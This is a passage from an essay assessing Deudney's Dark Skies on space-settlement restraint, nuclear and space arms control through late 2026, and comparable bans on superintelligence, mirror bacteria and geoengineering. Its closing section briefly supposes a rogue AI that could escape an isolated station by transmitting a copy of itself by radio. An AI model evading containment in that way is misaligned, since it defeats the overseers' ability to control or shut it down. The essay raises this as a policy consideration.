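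### Does Deudney want a world government?

Deudney distinguishes a government from a state. He wants authoritative rules that bind every country, which he is willing to call world government, but he opposes a world state, which would concentrate authority and armed force in one place. Two differing descriptions of his position are therefore both accurate. The World Government Research Network introduced him in 2016 as one of the leading theorists of world government, while McKenna reports that he wants to complement the system of independent states without replacing it.

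Nearly all early nuclear one-worldists wanted a world state. The American writer James Burnham proposed that the United States, while it alone had the bomb, destroy the Soviet Union and then form a world government. A committee in Chicago argued for a democratic federal state covering the whole world. More cautious federalists would have given the new state only a monopoly on nuclear weapons. They all feared that it would become a despotism, and Deudney thinks none of them found safeguards strong enough to rely on.

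Deudney also thinks a world state is out of reach. States have usually formed when one group defeated its neighbours or when several united against an outsider. Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a rival but very hard to conquer one, and the Earth has no outside enemy unless people settle space.

Deudney's alternative is a confederal union, meaning one whose members may leave. It would forbid its members to have deployed nuclear weapons, and the union itself would ideally have almost no armed force. The right to leave guards against tyranny and makes joining less frightening, but it is also the plan's weakest point. The United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001, left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 and announced its departure from the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. The recessed deterrent would make a withdrawal less dangerous,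 since a state that left the union would still have to rebuild its weapons. How much less depends on how long rebuilding takes, and Deudney gives no figure.

### Would powerful states agree to it?

In their 2009 chapter *Critical astropolitics*, Havercroft and Duvall complain that Deudney considers anarchy between states and a union of equals but pays little attention to empire, in which one state binds the others on its own terms. They write that "in effect he ignores power", since states differ greatly in their ability to control orbital space. As McKenna summarises their view, the kind of cooperation Deudney wants would leave American dominance in space unchanged.

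The word "ignores" is unfair, because Havercroft and Duvall themselves quote Deudney's 1983 warning that a state with effective control of space could rule the planet. *Dark Skies*, published eleven years after their chapter, treats this danger as a main reason for restraint. Their stronger objection is that nuclear weapons let a weaker state deter a stronger one, so abolishing them would help whichever country has the best conventional forces. Russia or China could reasonably see the plan as a way to make American power safer to use. Identical rebuilding sites would give them some protection, but they would have to trust it in a fast-moving conventional war.

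McKenna finds the arms control proposals too optimistic. He doubts that nuclear weapons will be abolished soon, and cites an estimate that modernising the American arsenal will cost $1.7 trillion over three decades. He also objects to a ban on weapons innovation. He argues that a new weapon may be good or bad depending on its use, and that precise weapons could spare civilians by replacing indiscriminate ones. In any case, he expects curious people to keep inventing weapons. He would rather start with a modest step, such as a code of responsible conduct for nuclear states.

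Deudney has a fair reply to the objection about abolition, because states under his proposal would keep the ability to rebuild. He can also answer the point about curiosity, since modern weapons come mostly from large organisations that governments set up and fund, and governments can cut that funding. The objection about precision is harder for him to answer. A general ban on testing would stop more accurate conventional missiles as well as far more destructive weapons. He could limit the ban to the most destructive capabilities, which would fit his own definition of whole Earth security, but someone would then have to decide which capabilities to include, and the accuracy that spares civilians also helps a missile destroy another country's nuclear forces.

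Deudney's best evidence that powerful states might agree is the end of the Cold War. He argues that one-worldist ideas reached Gorbachev partly through Soviet scientists who met Western physicists at the Pugwash conferences on arms control. Ronald Reagan, though strongly anti-communist, had opposed nuclear weapons since the 1940s. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan proposed abolishing all ballistic missiles. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine research on missile defence in space to the laboratory, while Reagan wanted the defences as insurance against cheating. A year later they agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

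This shows that hostile governments can give up a whole class of missiles, even while spending heavily on new ones. It is weaker evidence of how often that will happen. Deudney says that historians still argue over why the Cold War ended, and he describes Reagan's readiness to negotiate as almost miraculous.

Deudney blames the later collapse of the treaties on states that stopped maintaining them, not on arms control itself. This is a reasonable explanation of any one withdrawal, but a plan that depends on states keeping their agreements for centuries has to explain why they would, and their right to withdraw makes that harder.

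### Arms control in late 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, held each side to 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. The deal seems to have achieved little. By August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to extend the limits, Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two sides were not talking. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

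The tone improved in November. The American ambassador to NATO said that a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026). Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping then agreed in Shenzhen that nuclear risks need to be reduced, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a missile treaty two years after their declaration, but the 2026 one has so far come with no limits on weapons.

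The United States is pursuing a different answer to ballistic missiles. In January 2025 Trump ordered plans for a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. When Deaile wrote about it, the United States had warning satellites in orbit but no interceptors, and the head of US Space Command was arguing for orbital interceptors. Deaile thinks a shield could offer limited protection against a smaller power's missiles, but warns that a more ambitious one could make Russia and China doubt that they could retaliate. McKenna writes that after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia responded to the prospect of better defences by building a new generation of weapons.

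Orbiting interceptors would break Deudney's rule against weapons in space, although the Outer Space Treaty does not forbid them. He called an earlier scheme of this kind "starkly utopian" and predicted that rivals would disrupt it or build their own. Golden Dome has one practical advantage over zero ballistic missiles in that the United States can begin building it alone, while abolition needs the consent of every state that has the missiles, including North Korea.

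Talks on weapons in space have been stuck for years over what to ban. As McKenna recounts, Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing weapons in orbit, and the United States objected that nobody could verify it and that it dealt poorly with anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground. American officials also asked how anyone would tell a weapon from a satellite that repairs other satellites.

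A narrower approach has made more progress. In April 2022, the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. In December of that year, 155 states in the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution urging others to do the same, while Russia and China voted against it. The pledge leaves existing weapons in place, but it fits Deudney's preference for test bans. It also avoids the problem of defining a space weapon, since other countries can detect a violation by tracking the debris.

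## Could states forgo space settlement, and how does this compare with restraint elsewhere?

Deudney thinks states could forgo settlement. On page 381 of *Dark Skies*, in a line that Milligan quotes, he says that "nothing so difficult and dangerous as space colonization" is realistically inevitable. He was less sure in his 2016 interview, while he was writing the book. There he allowed that expansion "may indeed be inevitable" and asked only that people see it as a dystopia.

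Milligan finds the later claim less persuasive than other parts of the book. Nuclear weapons are immensely dangerous too, and he wishes states had given them up early, but he can't picture how they would have done it. He argues that even if the risk were ten times greater, that would not make up for the lack of a political path.

This argument addresses the danger of settlement but not its difficulty. Nuclear weapons gave states something they badly wanted at a price they could afford, whereas settlement has offered no comparable return. Nobody has set foot on the Moon for over half a century, as O'Callaghan (2026) notes in *The race to establish the first Moon base is on*. People stopped going because the trips were expensive and governments lost interest, not because a treaty kept them away. Restraint of this kind needs no agreement, but it lasts only until somebody is willing to fund the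 missions.

The United States and China are now pursuing space settlement. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that NASA plans landings from 2028 and living quarters in the 2030s, and CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) reports that China plans a permanent Moon settlement by 2040. SpaceX has long aimed to build a city on Mars. In a review of Deudney's book, Crawford expects much of this to happen whatever academics say, because the interests behind it are so strong.

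Some supporters of settlement are less confident. In *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement* (National Space Society, 2024), Skran warns that probably nobody will ever build a settlement unless companies win the legal right to mine space and sell what they make there. He also thinks that if SpaceX can't get permission to fly Starship, its largest rocket, no later project of that size has much chance. A government that wanted restraint could withhold these rights and permissions. The Outer Space Treaty already makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space, so licensing would be enough to restrain them.

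So the path Milligan considers missing does exist inside each country, but neither the United States nor China has much reason to take it while the other builds. *Media Monitor* describes the two countries' plans as nearly identical and reports that whoever arrives first will set the terms for the Moon. Lawmakers have also moved away from restraint. Milligan mentions legislation in the United States and Luxembourg that supports a right to extract minerals from asteroids.

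### Would it take coercion?

Fenwick objects that Deudney says too little about the "coercive apparatus" that would keep humanity on Earth. Deudney accuses space enthusiasts of pursuing ends so spectacular that they might justify any means. Fenwick replies that preventing extinction is the same kind of end, and that a government convinced a Mars colony would kill everyone could excuse much oppression.

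Deudney relies on agreements between states, an approach the reviewer in The New Atlantis sums up as "do together, never alone". The force needed to uphold these agreements would depend on what governments have to police. Nobody can leave for Mars in secret. Elon Musk has estimated that a self-sustaining city there would need about a million tonnes of cargo. Skran gives Starship's intended capacity as 150 tonnes to low orbit, so the cargo alone would take more than 6,600 launches, not counting flights to carry fuel for the onward journey. Governments could prevent those launches by controlling a small number of launch sites, without watching their citizens.

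A state that refuses to join is a harder problem. Skran thinks the greatest risk is that most world leaders, but not all, take Deudney's advice. If China alone kept developing the space near Earth, it might end up dominating the planet from there, which is one of the outcomes Deudney most fears. This is a strong argument against a partial ban. States could make their commitment conditional on every major launching state joining, but then a single refusal would keep the agreement from taking effect. Skran instead proposes that several powers build in parallel so that none can take control, which might preserve a balance but could also become an arms race in orbit.

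Enforcing a ban on space settlement would be much harsher once people had settled there. Governments would have to order families home or cut off the supplies that keep them alive. Those that want restraint without cruelty would have to agree on the ban before anyone moves.

### Is there a window, and could a federation make it safe?

Crawford accepts that an unregulated expansion would be dangerous. He thinks that if rival powers in space had no government over them, a deliberate attempt to hit Earth with a large asteroid would be more likely in the next few centuries than a natural impact big enough to destroy civilisation. But he worries that if humanity waits, it may miss "a narrow window of opportunity" to gain a foothold beyond Earth.

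He doesn't say what would close the window, but Skran suggests a nuclear war, a supervolcano, a culture that turns against growth, or people losing themselves in virtual worlds. Skran recommends hurrying because nobody knows how long the window will stay open. If it is very short, humanity dies out even if it hurries, and if it is very long, humanity survives even if it doesn't, but for lengths in between, hurrying saves the species.

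On this reasoning hurrying can never do harm, but that assumes what Deudney disputes. Leave aside the case where the window is too short for anyone. Let *p* be the chance that only those who hurry will make it, and *q* the chance that early settlement itself causes extinction. Suppose also, in Deudney's favour, that later settlement would be safe. Then:

- the chance of survival with hurrying is 1 − *q*
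- the chance of survival with waiting is 1 − *p*

Hurrying is better only if *q* is smaller than *p*, and none of the three writers estimates either number. Some of Skran's examples could also be reversed, since people who lost interest in growth would still be alive and could change their minds.

Crawford proposes reducing *q* through a federal world government that includes colonies from their founding. In his chapter on the book, he argues that federations expand easily. The United States grew from 13 states to 50, and he remarks that distant Hawaii is no different from a settlement on Mars as far as its federal institutions are concerned. A colony inside the federation would not threaten the Earth, and its people would have rights that local rulers could not easily take away.

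Deudney considers a federation of Earth and its space colonies (p. 352) but dismisses it as impractical, citing Britain's failure to federate with its settler colonies. Crawford calls the analogy forced because Britain was trying to unite colonies that already governed themselves, whereas he expects world government and space colonies to develop together over the next century or so.

Crawford also uses one of Deudney's own ideas against him. Deudney measures "effective distance" by the time it takes to communicate, and by this measure the whole solar system is smaller than the original United States. Crawford says a message would take at most about 20 minutes to reach Mars and about five hours to reach Pluto. In 1787, when the American constitution was written, a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks.

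That is a good answer for voting, debate and court hearings, but governments also need to send people, and sometimes soldiers. In 1787 troops could travel roughly as fast as a letter, and when farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a federal tax in 1794, George Washington had an army there by the autumn. A ship to Mars usually takes more than six months, and the planets line up well for the trip only about every 26 months. Settlers could receive a federal order in 20 minutes but ignore it for two years before anyone arrived to enforce it. Skran thinks long journeys would keep the peace by giving defenders time to prepare, but they would also give rebels time to prepare.

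Crawford's plan also has a timing problem. He admits that world government looks utopian today, but NASA wants people living on the Moon in the 2030s. He suggests intermediate steps, such as a world space agency under the United Nations or putting the UN's disused Trusteeship Council in charge of space, though he doubts that the UN is strong enough. If settlement is safe only within a federation that doesn't exist yet, his argument is a reason to wait. He and Deudney then disagree mainly about what should happen before settlement begins.

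### Would settlement make people safer?

Globus complains that Deudney never compares a future with settlements to one without them. In his own comparison, Globus extends his warning about waiting from nuclear war, supervolcanoes and runaway technology to asteroid impacts and pandemics. He argues that settlers could survive most of these threats and restore both people and other species to the Earth. Roy's (2020) review of Deudney's book, also titled *Dark Skies*, adds gamma-ray bursts, flashes of radiation from space that could strip away the Earth's ozone layer, which heavily shielded habitats would not need.

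Globus is right to ask for the comparison, but he overstates the case for settlement. Most of the threats on his list could strike long before any settlement is self-sufficient, and several would probably leave survivors on Earth. He notes in his own table that pandemics are usually not existential, and Milligan calls the idea that nuclear war could wipe out humanity "problematic". After a war or an eruption, the Earth would still have air, water and normal gravity, so well-stocked underground shelters could provide some of the same protection much sooner.

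Settlement offers the most protection against disasters that ruin the entire surface of the planet. Natural disasters of this kind are so rare that delaying settlement by a few centuries adds little risk. Runaway technology is a more urgent threat, but Globus's hope that empty space would slow even a superintelligent machine is weak, because settlements would be full of computers in radio contact with Earth.

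### Three other calls for restraint

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had already used the word "relinquishment" in his 2000 Wired essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He wanted people to give up the most dangerous lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Skran prefers what the inventor Ray Kurzweil called "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up particular dangerous uses and keeping the rest of a field. Three current proposals, like Deudney's, must specify how much to give up.

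In October 2025, scientists and public figures signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it in the United States. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

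The second proposal concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror cells, wrote in Science that researchers should not try to create such bacteria, and funders should not support the work, unless compelling evidence emerges that the bacteria would be safe.

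Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. Since 2022 a group of academics led by the political scientist Frank Biermann has campaigned for an international non-use agreement. Governments would promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, grant patents on it or allow outdoor experiments. The campaign has won support from some governments, but in 2024 the UN Environment Assembly could not agree on even a modest resolution on it.

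| | Space settlement | Superintelligent AI | Mirror bacteria | Solar geoengineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does it exist yet? | No | No, but companies are working towards it | No; in 2024 the scientists thought it at least a decade away | Not at scale, though much of the technology is familiar |
| Who could build it? | A few states and companies | A few leading companies, with others close behind | Nobody yet; later, perhaps many laboratories | Many states with enough money and aircraft |
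| Can others see a violation? | Yes, from the launches | Partly: data centres are visible, but their work is not | Hardly | Yes for large-scale use, less so for small tests |
| What private gain is lost? | Little so far | A great deal | Little | Some contracts and patents |
| What does one defection cost? | Little at first; later, in Deudney's view, catastrophe | Possibly a disaster nobody can reverse | Possibly a disaster nobody can reverse | Changed weather worldwide, and rapid warming if it suddenly stops |
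| What would end the ban? | Political reform on Earth | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Compelling evidence of safety | No set condition |

States need less trust to accept restraint in space than to accept restraint on mirror bacteria, because violations in space would be easier to see and slower to become dangerous. Launches are expensive and impossible to hide, and a state that broke the agreement would need many years to build anything that threatened others. Its rivals could respond or start building too in that time. By contrast, one secret laboratory that released mirror bacteria might leave nobody any time to respond.

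The financial sacrifice also looks small. Skran concedes that finding an economic reason to live in space will be a challenge. Bayesian Investor, a critic of Deudney, cites figures showing that natural resources made up only about 3 percent of rich countries' wealth in 2014, so asteroid metal would probably not transform their economies. The main temptation is strategic, because neither the United States nor China wants the other to write the rules for the Moon.

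Restraint is harder in space because a rocket that carries settlers can also launch weather satellites, telescopes and the monitoring satellites that Deudney wants more of. Skran regards the International Space Station, Starship and NASA's Moon programme as parts of a settlement process that has already begun, though he thinks work on a fully independent settlement may not start for a century. States would give up almost nothing today by banning independent colonies, but the rockets, mines and bases would be in place by the time the ban mattered. Banning those earlier steps instead would stop things that people want now.

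The AI bill has the same difficulty with its precursor traits, which is why Reason objected that it would criminalise existing systems. The line between what to allow and what to forgo is clearer for mirror life, because chemists can make mirror-image molecules for medicines without building a living cell. Because of this, and because little would be lost, mirror life is the easiest of the four to forgo, even though cheating would be hard to detect.

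Governments could cap the number of people living beyond the Earth for long periods, rather than limit rockets, and let one another inspect their bases, as parties to the Antarctic Treaty do. Research crews and robotic missions could continue under this cap, and China and the United States would not have to abandon their first bases. Agreement would be easier to reach now than later, because lower launch costs would let many more states and companies operate in space. In 2016 Deudney noted that enthusiasts were hoping for a thousandfold fall in these costs, and even part of that would be enough.

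Keeping the agreement for centuries would be the hardest part. Researchers could in principle produce the safety evidence that would end the bans on AI and mirror bacteria, but no experiment could show that humanity had become politically ready for space. Biermann's group faces a similar difficulty because it objects that the present international system can't govern geoengineering fairly. The reviewer in The New Atlantis asks how far ahead space policy can sensibly look, considers 1,000, 500, 250 and even 10 years, and observes that few societies or political systems have lasted a thousand. A rule with a fixed review every few decades would at least give each generation a reason to decide again.

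### What would AI change?

A cap on the number of people living in space would not restrict machines. Deudney discusses AI mostly as one of the dangers that settlement would make worse. Fenwick reports that he thinks people on Earth could not control distant colonies, and so could not stop them from developing dangerous AI. In Skran's more detailed account, Deudney's reasoning is that some libertarians want to settle space precisely so that they can pursue technologies that may be too dangerous for Earth, and that settlers in a harsh environment would use whatever made their lives easier. Skran thinks the second point is probably correct.

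He answers that independent settlements are at least several centuries away. By then, he argues, humanity will either have learned to limit AI or have succumbed to it. Settlers would not want a rogue AI to kill them either, so he imagines a joint "Solar Patrol" that enforces the limits everywhere. But a shared interest in survival hasn't stopped people on Earth from taking risks with AI, and the patrol would face the same long journeys as Crawford's federation. Roy thinks people will develop AI with or without space travel, unless a totalitarian world government prevents it. He would rather move dangerous research to isolated space stations that others could destroy if something went wrong. Isolation might contain a germ, but an AI could transmit a copy of itself by radio before anyone acted.

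Fenwick's main complaint is that Deudney leaves out the effect of AI on space settlement. He notes that readers who expect advanced AI fairly soon may find the book less relevant. He also points out that Deudney hardly discusses "digital people", minds running on computers, which many people expect to do most of the settling of the galaxy.

Machine settlement is a serious gap in Deudney's argument. Restraint is plausible partly because settling space is difficult, and much of that difficulty comes from keeping people alive. Machines need no air, food or return trip. Robots could build mines and habitats before any settlers arrived, which would cut the cost and shorten the warning time. Machine settlers would also differ from humans from the start, without the generations of separation that Deudney describes. His argument about tyranny would change too, because nobody could control machines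 by rationing their air. If AI makes settlement cheap within decades, states won't have several centuries to put the Earth in order first, and an agreement on space would have to cover self-sustaining machine industry as well as people.
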